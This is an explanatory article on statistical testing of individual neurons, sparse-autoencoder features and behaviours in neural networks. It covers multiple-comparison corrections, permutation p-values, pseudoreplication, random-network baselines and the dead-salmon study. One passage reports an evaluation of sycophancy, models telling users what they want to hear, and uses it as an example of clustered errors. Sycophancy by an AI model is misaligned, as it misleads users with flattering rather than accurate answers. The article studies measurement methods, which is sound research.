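# Multiple-comparison control and reproducibility when neurons, features and behaviours of neural networks are tested one by one

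## What it means to test a network one unit at a time

A neural network is a function with millions or billions of fitted numbers, and researchers who want to know how one works often examine its parts separately. They test whether each part is associated with a concept, such as positive sentiment or the past tense, and publish the parts that pass. A network has thousands of candidates, and for any concept, a few will match it by chance. Similarly, if 10,000 coins are each flipped ten times, about ten will land heads every time. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. The number of chance matches in the published list depends on how the researchers corrected for the number of tests and the threshold they set for passing. Reproducibility concerns whether the same list appears again with new data or in a newly trained network.

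### Neurons, features and behaviours

A neuron, or unit, is one of the numbers that a network computes on its way from input to output, and its value on a given input is its activation. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) describes a language model, a network that predicts how a text continues, with 4,096 units, one of which tracks sentiment. This unit's values after the model has processed film reviews from IMDb form two peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. Used alone as a classifier, the unit gets 7.70% of the reviews wrong, and using all 4,096 units lowers that error by only 0.58 percentage points. An effect this large is clear without a significance test, but weaker effects are harder to distinguish from chance.

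Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, called features, only a few of which are active on any input. An encoder turns the activation vector x into features z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation of x. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values in z, which pushes most features to zero. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for a single layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. He ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews through it, each labelled positive or negative, and looked for features that predict the label.

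A behaviour test scores only the network's outputs. For example, to test for gender bias in coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, a researcher feeds the network sentences about people in various occupations and measures how far its answers follow stereotype. An evaluation that reports the bias separately for each of 50 occupations has 50 units, just as a layer of 4,096 neurons has 4,096 units.

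All three kinds of unit lead to the same kind of table, with a row for every input, a column for every unit, and one more column for the concept. The researcher condenses each unit's column into a score, tests the score and reports the units that pass. Some pipelines have no real test at this step. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) scores each autoencoder unit against 11 concepts by how much more often it fires when the concept is present than when it is absent, treats every unit with a positive difference as a genuine detector, and then ranks the detectors. This is a weak filter against chance, because a unit that fires reasonably often but has no link to the concept will show a positive difference about half the time.

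### One neuron

Suppose a researcher wants to know which neurons in a layer respond to positive film reviews, and starts with one neuron. She runs 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews through the network. The neuron's average activation is 0.42 on the positive reviews and 0.36 on the negative ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group.

Her null hypothesis is that the neuron's activation has no association with the label in the population of reviews from which she drew her 2,000. If that is true, the difference of 0.06 arose by chance from which reviews she sampled. The typical size of such a chance difference is the standard error, which here is 0.5 × √(1/1000 + 1/1000), or about 0.022. The observed difference is 2.7 times as large. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large in either direction if the null hypothesis is true, is about 0.007.

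She rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below a significance level she chose beforehand, conventionally 0.05. If a neuron does not respond to sentiment, a valid test at that level will wrongly reject the null hypothesis at most one time in twenty, and this error is called a false positive. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which also depends on how many neurons respond to sentiment.

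Power is the probability that a neuron that does respond will pass the test. If the true difference is 0.06, a study with 1,000 reviews of each kind will detect it about 77% of the time, and a study with 100 of each about 14% of the time. A neuron that fails the test may therefore still respond to sentiment. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026), a study of networks that process DNA sequences, includes a similar caution about its own results. Enkhbayar, by contrast, tested 512 features, selected 129, and described the other 75% as noise or spurious correlation, although he had established only that his procedure did not select them.

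Effect size is the strength of the association, regardless of the number of inputs. One common measure divides the difference by the standard deviation. For this neuron that gives 0.06 / 0.5 = 0.12, a small effect, and the two groups of activations overlap almost entirely. The distinction between effect size and p-value matters more for networks than for patients, because running another 10,000 reviews through a network takes little time or effort. With 10,000 reviews of each kind, a difference of 0.015, a quarter of the first, gives a p-value of about 0.03. With enough reviews, a neuron can have a tiny p-value and still be nearly useless for telling good reviews from bad.

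Researchers test different null hypotheses. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which looks for interpretable neurons in networks for tabular data, tests the null hypothesis that no neuron is preferentially associated with any concept and no concept with any neuron. It assumes that under this hypothesis, the neurons' scores for a given concept are independent draws from the same distribution. A small p-value therefore means that a neuron is unusual among the neurons of its network, whereas in the film example it means that a difference is unusual among samples of reviews. If every neuron in a layer responded equally to sentiment, the film test would produce findings throughout the layer, while the test against other neurons would produce none.

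### Thousands of neurons

A significance threshold of 0.05 limits the chance of a false positive to one in twenty for a single test. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) work through the case of an analyst who tests 50 input variables of a model at this threshold when none of them matters. Each test has a 0.95 probability of avoiding a false positive. If the tests are independent, the probability that all 50 avoid one is 0.95^50, about 0.077, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 0.92.

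That figure assumes the tests are independent. If the 50 units were exact copies of one another, they would all pass or all fail together, and the chance would fall back to 0.05. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) notes that the chance of at least one false positive in m tests lies between the level of a single test and m times that level. The average number of false positives is m times the level however the tests depend on each other. If none of 32,768 features has a real effect, about 1,638 will pass on average at the 0.05 level. If the tests were independent, the count would rarely fall outside 1,560 to 1,720. Features of a real autoencoder are correlated, so the count can land well above or below its average, and a researcher with 2,000 hits cannot conclude from the surplus that some are real. Testing every feature against 11 concepts raises the average to about 18,000.

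Two error rates describe a whole list of findings. Both are defined for a family, the set of tests whose errors the researcher wants to control together. In the film example, the family contains the tests of all neurons in the layer. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that the list contains at least one neuron that does not respond to sentiment. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of such neurons in the list, where the share counts as zero if the list is empty.

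To see how they differ, suppose that 100 of a layer's 4,096 neurons respond to positive reviews, all equally strongly, and that the test has 80% power at the 0.05 level. The average outcomes at that level and at a stricter one would be as follows.

| Significance level | Responsive neurons in the list (of 100) | Unresponsive neurons in the list (of 3,996) | False share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
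| 0.05 | 80 | 200 | 71% |
| 0.001 | 31 | 4 | 11% |

At a level of 0.05, most of the neurons on the list are false positives, even though each test has its intended false-positive rate. Tightening the level to 0.001 removes most of the false entries but misses 49 of the 80 real neurons. A researcher who wants a shortlist for closer study might accept the 11% of entries that are still false. The stricter list's FWER, the chance of at least one false entry, is still 98% if the tests are independent. The FWER and the expected share of false entries are equal when no neuron responds at all, since any non-empty list is then entirely false. Correction procedures keep one rate or the other below a chosen value.

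The FDR is an average over repetitions of the analysis. Enkhbayar, whose procedure targets an FDR of 10%, proposes reporting that at most 10% of the 129 selected features are false. This overstates the guarantee. If the method's assumptions hold, the false share averages at most 10% over many such studies, but it may be higher in any one of them.

The family also has to include unreported tests. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of his 32,768 features without using the sentiment labels, so it is fair to count 512 tests. If he had instead kept the 512 features that correlated best with sentiment and tested them on the same sentences, the family would have included all 32,768.

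### The dead salmon

The standard warning about uncorrected tests comes from brain imaging. A functional MRI scanner tracks blood oxygen, as a stand-in for neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead 18-inch salmon in the scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling. The team had bought the salmon dead at a fish market and scanned it an hour later, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*.

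The analysis was ordinary for its time. For each of 8,064 voxels, the software compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. A voxel passed if its uncorrected p-value was below 0.001 and it was in a group of at least three adjacent voxels below that threshold. Sixteen voxels passed, some of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. When the researchers repeated the analysis controlling the FDR, and then the FWER, no voxels passed, even with the permitted error rate relaxed to 0.25.

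At a significance level of 0.001, about eight of 8,064 voxels would pass by chance. Sixteen passed, and there are plausible reasons for the excess. False positives come in clumps because neighbouring voxels share noise and the software blurred the images over 8 mm. The team also did not correct for the correlation of each voxel's signal over time, and this omission can make p-values too small.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues used the fish to criticise a real practice. In the journal article that followed the poster, they counted how many 2008 brain-imaging studies in five journals had corrected for multiple comparisons. The share ranged from 60% to 75% by journal, and 143 of the 490 studies in total had not corrected. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 presenters had.

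Brain imaging met this problem early because its usual method fits the same small model to each voxel of a scan separately, then maps the voxels that pass. A full volume has about 130,000 voxels, some 60,000 of them in a human brain. Neighbouring voxels are also strongly correlated, which makes the simplest corrections needlessly strict, so the field built methods that account for correlation and put them into every major software package. The table behind a brain map, with time points as rows and voxels as columns, has the same form as the table of reviews and neurons, and many of the methods carry over. The map does not carry over by itself, because the neurons of a typical layer have no fixed arrangement like that of voxels in physical space.

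Even an untrained network can yield statistically significant results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. The researchers fed it 300 IMDb sentences and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with the sentiment label. Some correlations were significant at an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, though the researchers expect that these weak correlations would not survive a correction.

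### A fixed network and a sample of inputs

Every p-value depends on a source of randomness, which in the film example is the choice of reviews. The network's weights are fixed, so rejecting the null hypothesis supports a conclusion only about this network and the population of reviews that was sampled. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* states that the test inputs must be independent draws from the population of interest and independent of the network's training data. Under that condition, the researcher may expect her neuron to separate new IMDb reviews, on average, as it separated the old ones. The test gives her no evidence about restaurant reviews or about a second network trained in the same way.

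Training starts from random weights and runs through the data in a random order, both fixed by a number called the seed. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish claims about an artifact, meaning one trained network, from claims about the procedure that produced it. To test claims about the procedure, they trained BERT 25 times with different seeds and released all 25 networks. If L(s) is the gender bias of the network trained with seed s, measured over all possible test sentences, a claim about the procedure concerns the average of L(s) over seeds. With a single network, more test sentences make the estimate of L(s) for that seed more precise but don't reduce the gap between L(s) and the average. Their Multi-Bootstrap method repeatedly resamples both the seeds and the test sentences, then estimates the uncertainty from the spread of the results. Molnar and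 colleagues make the same point about tests of how much a model relies on an input variable. Existing tests assume a fixed model, so an analyst who wants to account for variation from training has to refit the model several times.

Few researchers do this because it takes so much computation. One of the 25 training runs took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, for a model that is small by present standards. Neurons are also harder to compare across networks than behaviours are. A researcher can give all 25 networks the same sentences about occupations and compare the answers, but neuron 1,207 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 1,207 in another, so she must first decide which neurons, if any, correspond. Autoencoder features also depend on the autoencoder's own random seed, so training a second autoencoder on the same network can yield a different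 list of features to test.

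## How a single unit gets a p-value

The film example used a standard formula to get the p-value for the difference between two averages. To test a real neuron, the researcher first has to reduce its activations on each long text to one number, choose a score that measures the link between those numbers and the labels, and work out which scores would be likely if there were no link.

### One number per input, one score per neuron

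A language model computes each neuron's activation at every token (a word or part of a word), so a 200-token review yields 200 values per neuron. The researcher can summarise these by taking the average, the maximum, or the value at the last token. The choice affects which neurons stand out. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on one token and zero elsewhere, its average over 200 tokens is 0.025, but its maximum is 5. However, the maximum tends to grow with the length of the text, so if positive reviews are longer than negative ones, neurons unrelated to sentiment can appear to track it.

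The simplest score is the difference between the average activation on positive and on negative reviews, which was 0.06 in the film example. The correlation between activation and label rescales this difference to d × √(q(1 − q)) / s, where d is the difference, q is the share of positive reviews and s is the standard deviation over all reviews. The area under the curve (AUC) uses only the order of the activations. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive review has a higher activation than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The film neuron's AUC would be about 0.53 if both groups of activations followed a bell curve.

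All three scores miss a neuron that is moderate on negative reviews and either very high or very low on positive ones. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label, can detect such a neuron. However, an estimate from a finite sample is usually above zero even when the activation and label are unrelated, so the raw value means little by itself.

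*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) presented an early method for attaching a p-value to each neuron's label. The method averages each image neuron's activation over the image, then searches for the concept with the highest AUC. The AUC is equivalent to the statistic of the Mann–Whitney test, a standard rank test, so it can be converted to a p-value. For one neuron, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while the labels that the search found all had p-values below 0.005.

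That p-value is valid for a concept chosen in advance, but the search covered 1,000 image classes, 473 broader categories and logical combinations of them. With 50 images per class among 50,000, a neuron unrelated to any of the classes would typically have a best AUC of about 0.63 over the 1,000 classes, with a p-value near 0.001. A p-value below 0.005 is therefore weak evidence after such a search. The AUCs are better evidence. For one neuron, Bykov and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.96 for a label combining three kinds of vehicle.

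A score can be suitable for detecting a link between a neuron and a concept but poor at identifying which concept the neuron responds to. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested whether 18 scores respond when correct labels are removed and when wrong ones are added. Correlation passed and the AUC failed. If a neuron fires on exactly the 50 images of a class and half of their labels are deleted, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.71, but the AUC as Bykov and colleagues define it falls only from 1 to 0.9995. A high AUC for a rare concept therefore doesn't show whether the neuron responds to that concept or to something broader.

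Each additional summary or score is another chance to get a small p-value. A researcher who tries three summaries with four scores each and reports the smallest p-value has run twelve tests on the neuron, even though the tests are correlated.

### Shuffling the labels

The formula in the film example assumes that the difference between two averages follows a bell curve from sample to sample. This is reasonable for a neuron with moderate activations and 2,000 reviews, but poor for a feature that fires on six of them. A permutation test avoids the assumption. The researcher keeps the activations as they are, shuffles the positive and negative labels among the reviews, and recomputes the score. She does this B times. The p-value is

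p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

If 72 of 9,999 shuffles give a difference of 0.06 or more in either direction, the p-value is 73/10,000, or 0.0073, close to the figure from the formula. The real labelling is included in the count because, if there is no link, it is one more random labelling. With B shuffles, there are B + 1 equally likely labellings, so the chance that the real one gives one of the k largest differences in either direction is at most k/(B + 1).

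The 1 in the numerator counts the real labelling. Software that leaves it out can return a p-value of exactly zero, and *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns against feeding such zeros into a correction for multiple tests, because zero multiplied by any number of tests is still zero. If a researcher runs 1,000 shuffles for each of 32,768 features unrelated to the label, about 33 features will score higher on the real labelling than on all their shuffles by chance. Without the added 1, those 33 get p-values of zero and pass any correction. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula with the added 1 is exact when the shuffles give distinct labellings, none of them equivalent to the original.

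For one neuron, the difference of means and the correlation have the same permutation p-value, because shuffling does not change the standard deviation over all reviews. Other rescalings can change the p-value. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), which compares features between groups of texts, uses the raw difference. In that paper, dividing the difference by a standard deviation recomputed in each shuffle made the scores larger under random labels than under the real labels.

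### How small a permutation p-value can get

The smallest p-value the formula can give is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.0099 for 100. These values are low enough when testing one neuron but not when testing thousands. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of 32,768 features needs a p-value of at most 0.05/32,768, or about 0.0000015. Reaching that threshold with a feature's own shuffles takes at least 655,359 of them, and with that many, the feature passes only if no shuffle reaches its real score.

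A stable estimate of a small p-value takes many shuffles. The variance of a permutation p-value is about p(1 − p)/B, where B is the number of shuffles. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, a study of protein structures, uses this formula to calculate that a p-value near 0.05 needs about 1,900 shuffles for a standard error one tenth the size of the p-value. By the same calculation, a p-value near 0.0000015 needs about 65 million.

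The limit is more serious when each additional null score takes more computation. Shuffling labels does not require running the network again, and for a difference of means, each shuffle is a sum over stored activations. With 2,000 reviews and 32,768 features, 655,359 shuffles take about 43 trillion multiplications, which a current graphics processor can do in a few minutes at most. Computing that many null scores is impractical if each one requires training a new classifier or autoencoder.

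Geneticists, who test millions of variants, save computation by stopping early on unpromising ones. *Age and diet shape the genetic architecture of body weight*, a study of mice, shuffled the data for each variant until ten shuffled scores were at least as high as the real one, up to a limit of 100 million shuffles. Under this rule, a network feature whose true p-value is 0.5 would need about 20 shuffles, and features with no link would need fewer than 200 on average. Most of the computing goes to the few features that might pass.

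Another shortcut is to run a small number of shuffles, fit a smooth curve to the largest scores, and read smaller p-values off the curve. With 1,000 shuffles, the genetics software *eQTLMAPT* produced p-values down to 10⁻⁸, whereas counting can't go below about 10⁻³. The p-values below that limit depend on the assumed shape of the curve. *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging* found that with too few shuffles, the fitted p-values for single voxels were too large if the real score was included in the fit and invalid if it was left out. It recommends other methods when the p-values will go into an FDR correction.

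A researcher can also pool the shuffled scores of all features into one null distribution. This gives very fine-grained p-values immediately, but it requires every feature to have the same null distribution, and a feature that fires on six reviews has a different one from a feature that fires on half of them.

### Tokens, prompts and documents

A researcher with 2,000 reviews of 200 tokens each might treat the 400,000 tokens as 400,000 observations, without first summarizing each review. The p-values would be much smaller, but most of the reduction would be spurious. Tokens in one review share a topic, an author and a label, so a neuron that activates strongly on one of them tends to activate strongly on the others. Biologists call treating such related measurements as independent pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) found it in 12%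 of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in a further 36%.

Correlation within groups of observations multiplies the variance of an average by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect. It equals 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between members of a group. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits the formula to Kish. For reviews of 200 tokens and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so the 400,000 tokens give an average only as precise as about 19,000 independent ones would. The true standard error is 4.6 times the naive one, so if the test uses the naive one, a neuron with no link to sentiment has about a 67% chance of passing at the 0.05 level. Even with a correlation of 0.01, the chance is about 26%.

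A permutation test solves this only if the researcher shuffles the labels of whole reviews. If she shuffles labels among tokens instead, each shuffled review mixes positive and negative tokens, which never happens in the real data, and the null scores come out too close to zero.

Linguists encountered the same problem when they tested whether a word is more frequent in one collection of texts than in another. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests*, points out that texts are added to a collection whole, and that a word may appear several times in some texts and not at all in others. *Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora Using Inter-Arrival Times and Bootstrapping* reports that modelling every word as an independent draw makes many words look unexpectedly frequent.

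In evaluations of behaviour, the groups are usually prompts. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Google's Gemini models. Its 8,830 responses come from the same 350 prompts, given to eight model variants under three conditions. The correlation within a prompt is 0.171 and the design effect is 5.15, so the responses are equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and the published confidence intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow. Every main effect kept the same direction in a reanalysis by prompt, though a weaker effect might not have.

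The remedy is to average within each prompt or document first, or to use a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation within groups. As *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains, a group then counts as anything from one observation, if its members agree perfectly, to its full size, if they are uncorrelated. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses the prompt cluster as its basic unit of inference, because counting rows would have inflated one measurement's effective sample size more than a hundredfold. Clustered errors need about 50 groups, by the rule of thumb in *GYROval*. With 11 to 20 groups, a nominal 5% test has a false-positive rate of 8% to 12%.

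### Comparing a neuron with its neighbours

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* compares each neuron with the others in its network and gets p-values without shuffling labels. The network is TabPFN, a model for tabular data with 12 layers of 192 neurons each, or 2,304 in total. Its inputs are records from a hospital emergency department, and the concepts are the patients' diagnostic codes, from 24 broad groups down to 5,684 specific codes.

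For each pair of a neuron and a concept, the researchers estimate the mutual information and compute two p-values. One of them, the rank p-value, is the share of all 2,304 neurons whose mutual information with the concept is at least as high, so the fifth-ranked neuron gets 5/2,304. The negative logarithm of this share is the neuron's surprisal for the concept. Selectivity is the surprisal for one concept divided by the neuron's total surprisal over all C concepts. A neuron that ranks high for one diagnosis and low for all others has a selectivity near 1.

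The null hypothesis is exchangeability, meaning that no neuron or concept has a preferred partner. The researchers also assume that a neuron's surprisals are independent draws from the same distribution. The selectivity p-value, which is the probability of a selectivity of at least s, is then (1 − s)^(C − 1). To combine the two p-values, they multiply the smaller one by 2NC, where N is the number of neurons, C is the number of concepts and the 2 accounts for there being two p-values, and cap the result at 1.

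For each of four prediction tasks, they then pick the pair with the best balance of surprisal and selectivity. The ranks below follow from the published surprisals.

| Prediction task | Diagnosis group | Neuron's rank of 2,304 | Selectivity | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 5 | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Hospitalisation | Transport accidents | 7 | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
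| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 7 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The neuron in first place has the worst combined p-value because the best possible rank p-value is 1/N, and multiplying it by 2NC gives 2C, which is always above 1. The rank can therefore never make a pair significant. This is expected because some neuron must come first for every concept even if all the activations are noise. The researchers acknowledge that selectivity alone effectively decides significance.

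The selectivity p-value depends heavily on exchangeability. A neuron that carries little information about anything will rank near the bottom for most concepts, with surprisals close to zero. A single high rank by luck can then push its selectivity towards 1. The researchers also note that their assumption ignores layer structure and the hierarchy of diagnoses. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) raises a related concern about attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Heads in one layer share their inputs, so a test that counts each head as an independent observation overstates the evidence.

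At most, the two significant results show that these neurons are more selective than would be likely under the assumed null. None of the selected neurons responds almost exclusively to one diagnosis, as a grandmother cell would.

### Random networks as a comparison

Shuffling the labels breaks the link between activations and concept but does not change the network. A researcher who wants to test something else, such as whether the network learned the concept in training, needs a different null distribution.

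| Null distribution | What stays the same | What a small p-value supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The activation is associated with the label |
| Network with random weights | The architecture, inputs and labels | The association is stronger than in an untrained network |
| Random layers on top of trained embeddings | Also the vectors for single tokens | The trained layers add to what the token vectors already contain |
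| Random rotation of a layer's activations | All distances and angles between activation vectors | The concept lines up with a single neuron better than with an arbitrary direction |

A test against shuffled labels and a comparison with random networks can disagree about the same neuron. In a language model with random weights, every token still has its own random vector, so some neurons will by chance have higher values for "excellent" than for "awful". Their association with sentiment is real and holds on new reviews too. With enough data, these neurons will therefore pass the shuffled-label test and any multiple-comparison correction that follows. Comparing them with neurons in other random networks can show that they are ordinary.

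Rotation suits tests of single neurons because it changes a single neuron's score but usually doesn't affect how well a linear classifier performs on the whole layer. After the rotation, each coordinate is a mixture of the old neurons, but the classifier can still do equally well because its weights can be rotated to match.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations, predicted sentiment with better than trivial accuracy from the same random BERT that gave significant correlations in the uncorrected map described earlier. The researchers therefore trained probes on the real network and on 100 copies with fresh random weights, then applied the permutation formula with random networks in place of shuffles.

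On IMDb sentiment, with 1,000 sentences, the probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing. None was statistically distinguishable from the probes on random networks, although the gap widened in the later layers. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), with 500 sentences, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks, and that lead was much smaller than their lead over guessing. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical information, because much of it is already in the token vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

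The geography experiment used Pythia-160M, another small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the random copies, so training had added spatial information beyond what the token vectors held.

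With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099. A Bonferroni correction across BERT's 12 layers requires 0.0042, so no layer could have passed, however far it scored above the random networks. Passing would have required at least 239 random networks. Measuring a layer's distance from the random networks in standard deviations avoids this limit, but turning that distance into a p-value requires an assumption about the shape of the null distribution.

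Each of these probes combines all the activations in a layer, so a significant result does not show which neurons hold the information. There could also be a single neuron that scores much better than those in random networks even if the layer's result is not significant. To test a single neuron this way, a researcher would have to choose what to compare it with, because neuron 1,207 has no counterpart in a random copy of the network. She could, for example, use the highest score in each random network.

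### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Autoencoder features have the same problem, which is more surprising because researchers value them for being easy to interpret. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of those models. One version replaced each weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance, and another used the model's weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent meaning.

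To score a feature, a language model read texts on which the feature fires and wrote an explanation. It then used this explanation to judge which marked tokens in other texts really activated the feature. This was done for 100 features per autoencoder, and the accuracy was measured as an AUC. In the largest model, the curves for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored noticeably lower.

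The score did not capture one difference between the features. In random networks, they tended to fire on one or a handful of tokens at every depth, while in trained networks they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. An explanation such as "fires on the word 'river'" is accurate and scores well, but a feature can fit it even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not prove learned computation. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

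Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, they froze the encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature fires, at their random starting values. In others, they kept the decoder directions at or near their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing the network's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability scores come from single runs, so the 0.03 gap is hard to judge.

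They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones the autoencoders recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features, mostly the most frequent, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder feature can therefore have a valid, tiny p-value for a concept without being one of the features used to build the activations.

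### What a correction leaves in place

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the map of the random BERT, which a correction would probably clear, as the easy case. The hard cases are effects that are large compared with chance and ordinary compared with a random network. The paper separates four kinds of failure:

- Estimation error is variation due to the sample, the seed or the settings, and includes missing corrections.
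- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted type fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between quantity and claim occurs when, for example, a researcher finds that a probe can read a concept from a layer and reports that the network computes it.

Corrections address only part of the first problem. Random networks help with the last, and the researchers consider non-identifiability the deepest problem. Their minimal example is a network with one input, either 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, that both copy it. The output is 1 if either node is 1. Each node alone reproduces the network's behaviour when the other is switched off, and testing more inputs will never settle which one is responsible. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 does help, because the output changes to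 1, which an explanation based on B alone fails to predict.

The paper answers five opposing views. Some researchers expect better methods to solve these problems without a statistical framework. The paper replies that many fixes so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are statistical remedies under other names. This describes the history fairly, but it doesn't show that a general framework would have produced the fixes sooner. Realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, and the paper responds that they need evidence that singles out that algorithm. Others would choose the simplest explanation, but that rule fails in the two-node example because A and B are equally simple.

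The remaining two views are closer to the paper's own. The first treats explanations as descriptive statistics of a function. The researchers accept this for observations, but not for claims that a component carries out a step, because those claims require interventions. The second judges explanations by their practical usefulness. The researchers reply that a benchmark of usefulness also needs a null distribution and a measure of uncertainty.

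The researchers exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Much of the unit-by-unit testing in this field begins as exploratory work. A scan of 32,768 features for candidates needs no random-network control if a later experiment tests the candidates, but it needs one if the researcher publishes the list as concepts the network has learned.

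## Correcting for many tests

A researcher who tests many neurons must account for the number of tests when deciding which p-values are significant. Suppose she tests ten neurons and gets the p-values 0.001, 0.0053, 0.010, 0.018, 0.024, 0.040, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Without a correction, six neurons are significant at the 0.05 level. The standard corrections leave between one and five, because they control different error rates and rely on different assumptions about dependence between the tests.

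### Bonferroni and Holm

Bonferroni's correction divides the level α by the number of tests m and rejects every null hypothesis whose p-value is at most α/m. With ten neurons, the threshold is 0.005, so only one neuron passes. The correction keeps the FWER, the chance of at least one false positive, at or below α. There are at most m unresponsive neurons, and each passes with a probability of at most α/m, so their probabilities sum to at most α. The chance that at least one of them passes is never larger than this sum, however the tests depend on one another.

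Holm's procedure has the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and rejects at least as many hypotheses. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), the third with α/(m − 2) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. With m = 10 tests and α = 0.05, a smallest p-value of 0.001 is below 0.05/10, or 0.005, and a second of 0.0053 is below 0.05/9, or about 0.0056. The third, 0.010, is above 0.05/8, or 0.00625, so Holm rejects two hypotheses.

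Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false positive at or below α. Suppose that m₀ of the m neurons are unresponsive. Before the first false positive, the procedure has rejected the null hypothesis only for responsive neurons, of which there are m − m₀, so the threshold at that point is at most α/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ unresponsive neurons has a p-value that small is at most α. In a large layer, the gain over Bonferroni is tiny. After 100 rejections among 32,768 features, Holm's threshold is only 0.3% looser.

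Bonferroni is still convenient for confidence intervals. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which deals with estimating the effects of intervening on parts of a network, warns that ordinary intervals are optimistic if a researcher scans K components and picks the best-looking one. One of its remedies is to allow each interval an error probability of δ/K, where δ is the total error probability accepted across all K components.

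### Shuffling the labels once for all neurons

Bonferroni and Holm are stricter than necessary when neurons are correlated. If a layer of 4,096 neurons consisted of 64 groups of 64 exact copies, there would be only 64 distinct tests, and a threshold of 0.05/64 would be enough, but Bonferroni would use 0.05/4,096, which is 64 times stricter. The permutation test on the maximum score, which Westfall and Young published in 1993, adapts to such correlations. *Multiple testing* (2026) describes it as by far the most popular resampling method for controlling the FWER.

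The researcher shuffles the labels among the reviews, recomputes every neuron's score with the same shuffled labels, and records only the largest score. She does this B times. The adjusted p-value of neuron j, which she compares directly with α, is

p_j = (1 + number of shuffles whose largest score is at least neuron j's real score) / (B + 1).

Each review keeps its full set of activations, so neurons that are correlated in the real data stay correlated in the shuffled data. In the layer of copies, the largest of 4,096 scores is the largest of 64 distinct scores, so the threshold is correct even if the researcher doesn't know about the groups. Computing the result requires the activations, so the ten p-values of the example are not enough.

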